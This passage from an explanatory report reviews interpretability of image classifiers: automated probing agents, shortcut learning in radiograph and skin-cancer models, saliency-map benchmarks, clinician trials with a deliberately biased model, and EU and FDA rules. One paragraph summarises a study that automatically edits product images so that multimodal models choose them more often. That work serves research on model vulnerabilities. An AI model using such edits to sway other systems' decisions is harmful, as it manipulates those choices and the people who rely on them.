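The effect has the same direction in the real photographs as in the generated ones, so the image generator is unlikely to have produced all of it. But the real photographs were chosen because they contain a crosswalk rather than edited to add one, so they may differ in other ways. People at crossings may also be closer to the camera or less hidden by parked cars. The poster words the conclusion differently, as "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts", so the pose may matter as well as the place. Replacing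 the crosswalk with plain road while leaving the person untouched would separate the effect of the crosswalk from that of the pose.

The result for teachers is also hard to call a fault, because without a classroom, little in a photograph may show that someone is a teacher. Li and colleagues let users decide whether a dependency is harmful.

### No saliency map among the baselines

None of the baselines is a saliency map, so we can't tell from the study whether an agent that probes finds more causes than a person or program that reads maps. The closest baseline to a static explanation is the MILAN-style one, which works from a fixed set of high-scoring images. SAIA's advantage over it is some evidence that running experiments works better than only examining fixed images.

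A direct comparison could give the same language model saliency maps of the top images instead of the generator and editor. It would be cheap, since a full ten-round run of SAIA costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. But it would need different classifiers. In the benchmark models, the attribute acts as a switch that a tiny change to a pixel almost never flips, so a gradient map would reflect only the object detector. Occlusion could still detect the attribute, but trained networks would be fairer to the other saliency methods.

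### Shared habits and circular tests

An agent brings its own expectations to the search. Roughly 60 of the benchmark models depended on a person's age or gender. About half of these followed a familiar association, such as aprons worn by women, and the rest reversed it. SAIA's descriptions were less predictive for the reversed models, although self-checking improved those descriptions too.

Image generators have similar tendencies. The one used here almost always drew a man when the prompt was "a person wearing a tie". Li and colleagues tested how this affected SAIA's analysis of a tie detector that favoured men. They replaced "a person" with "a man" in some share of the prompts, from none to all, and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the detector's dependence on gender every time but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men, presumably because it had few low scores to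 compare with the high ones.

In another test, the researchers blanked half the prompts, so the generator returned unrelated images. SAIA detected the problem in 80 per cent of these trials. But unrelated images are easy to spot, and the study didn't test whether it could detect subtle side effects, like the earrings that human researchers overlooked in their matched faces.

Self-checking can't correct an error that the generator repeats. Suppose a bird classifier relies on bright sunlight, and the generator draws every beach in sunshine and most other places under cloud. The agent concludes that the classifier relies on beaches. It then checks this with ten more sunny beaches and ten cloudy scenes, all 20 images score as predicted, and the agent stops without finding the true cause. Photographs of beaches on overcast days would expose the mistake. A second generator might too, unless it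 also drew beaches only in sunshine. The agent's self-check used Flux, but the appendix marks DALL·E 3 as "used for the evaluation", so the final grades may have been partly protected from this kind of error.

Better-looking images aren't necessarily more representative. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on images from generators released between 2022 and 2025, then tested them on real photographs. They report a "performance regression" with the newer generators, even though the images look striking.

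### Agents in 2026

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of SAIA's benchmark with a 2026 model. The existing results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now far behind the best models, so they probably understate how well a current agent would plan its experiments. But a better language model wouldn't by itself fix an image generator that makes every beach sunny.

The tools have become easier to run. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used MAIA with GPT-4o for $65 to $116 per 100 neurons, and about 10 to 20 neurons per 100 needed a second run because the first gave no description. Three openly available models failed as replacements for GPT-4o, partly because they couldn't write working code. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) was using a compact version of MAIA on local models, with a limit of 25 rounds and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 for each answer.

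Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) automated a similar loop in *Visual Persuasion*, with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and Google's Nano Banana as image editor. They studied how nine models that process images and text choose between pictures of products, houses, job candidates or hotels. The program repeatedly edits a picture so that the models choose it more often, without changing what it shows. The edits significantly shifted the models' choices, and people's too. But a winning picture may have new lighting, a new background and new framing at once, so it doesn't reveal which change mattered. Another automated step looks for themes across the winning edits.

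*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an agent that studies the inner parts of language models. The agent, tested with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes down before each experiment which result would refute its hypothesis. An agent probing an image classifier could easily do the same, which would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome score.

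*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that designed its own experiments on six tasks. It did only about as well as the same model given a fixed set of results to interpret in one pass. The agent also showed signs of having memorised at least one published answer. An agent auditing a radiograph classifier might suggest a hospital tag because it has read about them. That would be a good first guess, but a correct answer wouldn't show that the agent could find an unfamiliar cause.

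Another way to avoid the generator's habits is to use only real images. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, rank photographs by how well a model thinks they match a word such as "person". A second model captions them all, and the program compares how often each feature appears among the top photographs and in the whole collection. If the captions mention a feature in a share $t$ of the images that contain it and a share $f$ of those that don't, the expected difference is

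$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (t - f)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

The direction is therefore right as long as $t$ exceeds $f$. This assumes that captioning errors are equally common in the top photographs and the rest. That assumption could fail if, for example, sharp photographs are more common in the top group and have more accurate captions.

Fifteen of the associations found in one collection of faces could also be checked in a second, and 14 had the same direction in both. For one model, photographs captioned as showing an Asian woman were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top matches for "person" than in the first collection as a whole. In the second collection, the gap was 16.8 points. The method didn't change anything in these photographs, so the model may have been responding to some other property they shared. But the method doesn't require anyone to suspect an association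 beforehand, and an agent with an image editor could test these associations one by one.

People still have to check what such agents report. Tan (2025) argues in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting the results, rather than getting agents to run experiments. SAIA makes part of that review fairly easy because it can export a log of its prompts, images and scores. A reviewer can pick out the few edits the conclusion depends on and repeat them on real photographs.

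## What is at stake in medicine, driving and face analysis?

Most of the classifiers discussed so far sorted birds, dogs or faces, and little depended on whether anyone understood them. In a hospital, managers who misunderstand what a classifier relies on can install one that fails on their patients, and doctors who misunderstand it can accept a wrong diagnosis. Medicine also has the best evidence on such mistakes, though most of it comes from stored images and written cases rather than from following patients.

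### Shortcuts in COVID-19 radiographs

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) trained networks in the same way and concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. The hospital tag mentioned at the beginning comes from this paper.

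The training data made shortcuts easy to learn. The 408 positive radiographs came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while all 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish radiographs also did much worse on images from elsewhere, even though their positive and negative images came from the same region.

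To find out what the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps with Expected Gradients, the method that averages over many baselines. The baselines here were radiographs without COVID-19. They also trained two image generators. One, $G$, makes a negative radiograph look positive, and the other, $F$, does the reverse. To discourage unnecessary changes, the training penalised

$$\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1$$

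which is the difference between a radiograph $x$ and the version that comes back after conversion in both directions. The table compares what the two methods showed. A dash means that the paper describes no change there.

| Part of the radiograph | Saliency maps | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Sometimes marked | Made more or less opaque |
| Letters showing left or right | Often marked | Added or removed |
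| Arrows and other annotations | Marked | Added or removed |
| Image borders | Marked | Brightness changed |
| Shoulders | Often marked | – |
| Diaphragm and outline of the heart | Marked | – |

The methods largely agreed on location, but the generated images also showed which property differed. A mark on a lung doesn't identify the property, whereas a lung that turns cloudy resembles what radiologists look for. However, the generators learned how the positive and negative images differ without access to the classifier, so they might have changed features that the classifier didn't use. The classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the new class, which shows that the combined changes were enough to change the prediction but not which of them mattered.

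Manual edits answered that question for two features. The researchers first swapped the letters that mark left or right between a positive and a negative radiograph. This lowered the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 for the positive radiograph and raised them by 13.85 for the negative one. The increase multiplied the predicted odds by about a million. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive radiograph's log-odds as much as the letters did, and that only four raised the negative radiograph's log-odds more. The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative radiograph to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive ones. This raised the log-odds by 6.57, more than nearly all random patches did.

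This case counts in favour of saliency maps, since they highlighted the letters and the shoulders and the edits confirmed both. But the researchers already knew from the Spanish radiographs that something was wrong, and they had many maps. DeGrave (2024) reports in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* that developers of earlier COVID-19 models had published only one to three maps each. If those few happened to highlight the lungs, they could easily have looked reassuring.

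Testing a classifier at a second hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that positive and negative patients differed in their position on the radiograph in both the original and the Spanish data. A network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy on the Spanish data for the wrong reason.

Other shortcuts affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests for them with networks that each detect one property. If such a network can separate the positive radiographs from the negative ones, a classifier could use that property as a shortcut. The paper reports that the two groups differ in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. As with the planted blur, a heat map would be a poor way to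 find such differences.

The main documented harm from these shortcuts is that the models were of little use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found a lack of clinically viable radiology models a year into the pandemic, and gives shortcut learning as a major reason. This does not show that a shortcut led to a patient's misdiagnosis.

Shortcuts can be more dangerous when they depend on treatment. DeGrave describes systems for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert once they have recognised the condition. Such a system could do well on stored radiographs and still miss the untreated patients who need it most. Investigators also found that a skin-cancer system approved for sale in Europe relied partly on violet surgical ink. They probed it by comparing its output before and after applying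 the ink to the skin. Because they changed the skin instead of the photograph, traces of image editing couldn't explain the result.

### How well maps locate disease

Many evaluations of medical saliency maps ask whether the maps mark the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference answer, and three others outlined it independently to show how well a person does. The researchers also turned each saliency map into an outline by keeping only its brighter part. They then measured how much an outline $A$ overlapped with the reference outline $B$:

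$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

An overlap of 1 is a perfect match. The second measure, the hit rate, is the share of images in which the brightest point of the saliency map falls inside the reference outline. For the human comparison, radiologists chose the point they considered most representative. The two measures can disagree. In one radiograph with fluid around a lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest point was inside the outline.

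Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. In the July 2022 version of the paper, its average overlap was 26.6 per cent lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent lower. It did worst on lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2 per cent lower. It did better than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where its overlap was 56.1 per cent higher. The maps performed worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

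A network can recognise something that its map fails to locate. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on a device only 36 per cent of the time. The map's resolution may explain part of this. On a radiograph 2,000 pixels wide, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid is about 143 pixels across, much too coarse to trace a thin tube.

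Saporta and colleagues point out that when a map misses the disease, the network may be relying on something else and the map may correctly show this. Alternatively, the network may use the disease while the map misrepresents it, or both may be at fault. Their measurements can't distinguish these cases. A good score is also ambiguous, because a map may mark diseased tissue only because the tissue is conspicuous.

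A test based on the network's output can therefore give a very different ranking. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a test that restores a radiograph in the order given by a map and records how quickly the prediction recovers. A variant of Integrated Gradients scored 0.735 (higher is better), a random order 0.683 and Grad-CAM only 0.594. The network may have used areas outside the disease, or the partly restored radiographs may have been so unfamiliar that the predictions meant little. The paper advises caution with this measure because its results differed from those of a related measure and from the researchers' own view of the maps.

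Saporta and colleagues conclude that saliency maps aren't reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions. Their results can't show whether the maps or the networks were at fault, but they still support this conclusion, because a doctor looking at a misplaced highlight can't tell which is at fault either.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

An accurate map may not protect patients if clinicians don't act on it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Between April 2022 and January 2023, the participants reviewed cases of acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest radiographs, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary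 disease was the cause.

Participants first saw two cases without AI. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A randomly chosen 226 of them also saw heat maps, and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

One of the biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of its heat maps, which marks the collarbones, other chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs. The researchers had trained the network behind it to predict age and then presented it as a pneumonia detector. Another model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its heat map marked body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

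Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy with each kind of help, in percentage points with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but the maps did not fully protect clinicians from the models' bias, since those who saw them were still clearly less accurate than they had been without AI.

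Unlike many maps in earlier experiments, these gave useful evidence about the fault. Bright collarbones on a supposed map of pneumonia were a reason to doubt the prediction. But the map showed only a location, and the clinician still had to work out that bone density reveals age and that the model was using age to predict pneumonia. A written warning that the model is more likely to predict pneumonia in older patients would have removed that step. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test such a warning or let clinicians probe the model.

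The trial shows that a biased model can make clinicians less accurate and that a heat map may not prevent this. The clinicians weren't treating the patients they read about, so the trial didn't measure how often such errors injure people. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, but also has less time and more distractions.

In a separate experiment in 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest radiographs with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly supported the advice, and the other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation, so the boxes didn't come from a saliency method. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

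| AI advice | Boxes on the radiograph | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8 | 85.3 |
| Wrong | 23.6 | 26.1 |

When the advice was right, the boxes led to significantly more correct diagnoses than the examples did. Most physicians in both groups followed the advice when it was wrong, and the small difference between the groups could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also tended to adopt the advice more quickly, whether or not it was right, which suggests that the boxes helped partly by making people check less. Checking less works well while a system is usually right, but it is dangerous if the system has an unnoticed fault. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

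Reviews of similar research also find mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* lists 13 studies of how explanations affect performance, of which five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* covers seven studies of medical imaging. In four of them, explanations were associated with greater trust, which is an improvement only if the predictions are reliable.

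*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* summarises a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks, Rudolph and colleagues, who varied how a language model explained its advice to radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a more familiar format in medicine, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. These were written explanations, so the results may not apply to heat maps, but they show that the format of an explanation can affect clinicians' accuracy.

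*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* compares three explanation formats for a system that judges how far a cancer has spread. In interviews, radiologists found that one format, IFA, helped them check individual lesions and notice local errors, but didn't help them judge how the system had combined the lesions into an overall stage.

### Dermatologists describe what changed

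The most thorough medical example of probing concerns classifiers that tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined five of them in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, later published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps for the public, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. Two others, DeepDerm and ModelDerm, came from academic research. DeGrave's team built the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, to resemble the winner of a 2020 competition.

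The procedure had four steps:

1. For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator to alter a photograph so that the classifier's output changed. They did this separately for ordinary photographs and for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.
2. The generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier considered benign and one that it considered malignant.
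3. Two dermatologists independently compared the versions without knowing which was which. They said which looked more like melanoma and described every difference in their own words.
4. The researchers counted how often each difference occurred and whether it was more common in the benign or the malignant versions.

If the generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both generated versions are blurred, so dermatologists comparing them won't mistake blur for something the classifier uses, as they might if they compared one version with the original. Because the dermatologists gave free descriptions, nobody had to choose a list of possible causes in advance.

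The dermatologists described a mixture of medical signs and doubtful cues.

| Difference | Usual effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Darker growth | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the growth | More malignant |
| Darker surrounding skin, in ordinary photographs | More malignant |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier |
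| More hair | More benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in ordinary photographs |
| More textured surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |

Dermatologists also use the first two signs. The researchers found no medical literature establishing the properties of the surrounding skin as common signs of melanoma, although some of these properties may be informative. Brown spots, for instance, can indicate past sun exposure.

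DeGrave and colleagues then tested one of these findings, the effect of a pink tint, by shifting the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images and running all five classifiers again. The tint usually covered the whole image, which suggested that the classifiers were reacting to lighting or camera settings. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had indicated. A change in lighting could therefore shift the two classifiers' predictions for the same patient in opposite directions.

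The colour test also shows that the counts in step 4 aren't reliable measures of importance. Dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42 per cent of pairs, but the colour shift affected DeepDerm most. These counts depend partly on what the generator can easily change and on what people notice.

Colour was the only finding the researchers could test this way, because they could not reliably change most of the others one at a time. Darker skin was especially hard to isolate, since the generated images may have been showing a different skin tone, poorer lighting or both. If the classifiers respond to skin tone itself, they may wrongly suspect cancer more often in people with dark skin. A response to lighting could have a similar effect, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

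The researchers suspect that saliency maps would have missed most of these differences. That seems likely, because colour, texture and pigmentation overlap in the same part of the picture. But the researchers didn't ask dermatologists to name causes from saliency maps, so the study didn't test this.

The method also depends on what people can see and describe. DeGrave notes that networks can predict a patient's race from radiological images, and that researchers who investigated couldn't find a clear basis for these predictions. An edit might change the features behind such a prediction without any doctor being able to say what had changed.

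All five classifiers performed poorly on photographs that none of them had used in training and that included a wider range of skin tones. This is direct evidence of unreliable predictions, including by apps available to the public. It is unknown whether anyone delayed treatment because of a pink tint.

### Driving and face analysis

In driving, a wrong explanation could hide the conditions under which a detector fails. If a saliency map for YOLOv8 marked only the pedestrian, engineers might not think to test the detector away from crosswalks, where its scores were much lower.

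In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software kept changing its classification of her and that its design didn't account for jaywalking pedestrians. The crash shows how serious the harm can be when a system handles pedestrians differently depending on where they cross. But the fault lay in the design rather than in a learned shortcut, and the Board didn't attribute the crash to a misleading explanation.

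In face analysis, an employer who used the smile classifier to assess job interviews could see its saliency maps highlight the mouth, conclude that it relied only on expressions, and unknowingly reject applicants because of their skin tone. A wrong explanation could also lead developers to fix the wrong thing. The gender classifiers tested on matched faces were affected by hair length and hardly at all by skin colour, so adding more dark-skinned women with long hair to the training data might not have fixed their errors.

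Face recognition, which matches a face to a person's identity, has caused documented harm. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a system falsely matched his driving-licence photograph to a suspect in a security video. Investigators trusted the match too much, and a saliency map played no known part in the error. In both driving and face analysis, the documented harm comes from wrong outputs and people's reliance on them. Wrong explanations could plausibly cause harm too, but the evidence is much weaker than in medicine.

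### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with explanations in three articles. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe any features that help to explain the output. Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The clinicians who followed the biased model showed that tendency.

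When an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to uses listed in the Act's third annex, including some kinds of face analysis and emergency triage. A classifier of radiographs normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list, so a misdiagnosed patient usually couldn't rely on Article 86. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle legislation, and Articles 13 and 14 don't apply to them directly.

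Under the original timetable, the three articles were to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in the annex and August 2028 at the latest for products. Under either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to AI in medical devices as of December 2026.

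None of the three articles explicitly requires anyone to test whether an explanation identifies the true cause of a prediction. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but only for the AI system's performance. A regulator could still argue that a misleading heat map breaches Article 13 because it prevents users from interpreting the output correctly.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees AI in medical devices. According to the University of Michigan, the FDA asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles on transparency, in which they recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance and, when available, logic.

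Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 comes closer to requiring a test. It warns that badly designed explanation tools and visualisations can mislead users, and recommends that manufacturers validate them. But FDA guidance isn't legally binding, and validation can mean different things. For example, the heat maps of the model that relied on age highlighted the bones, so they would have passed a test of whether they marked the true cause, but not a test of whether clinicians could use them to recognise a bad prediction.
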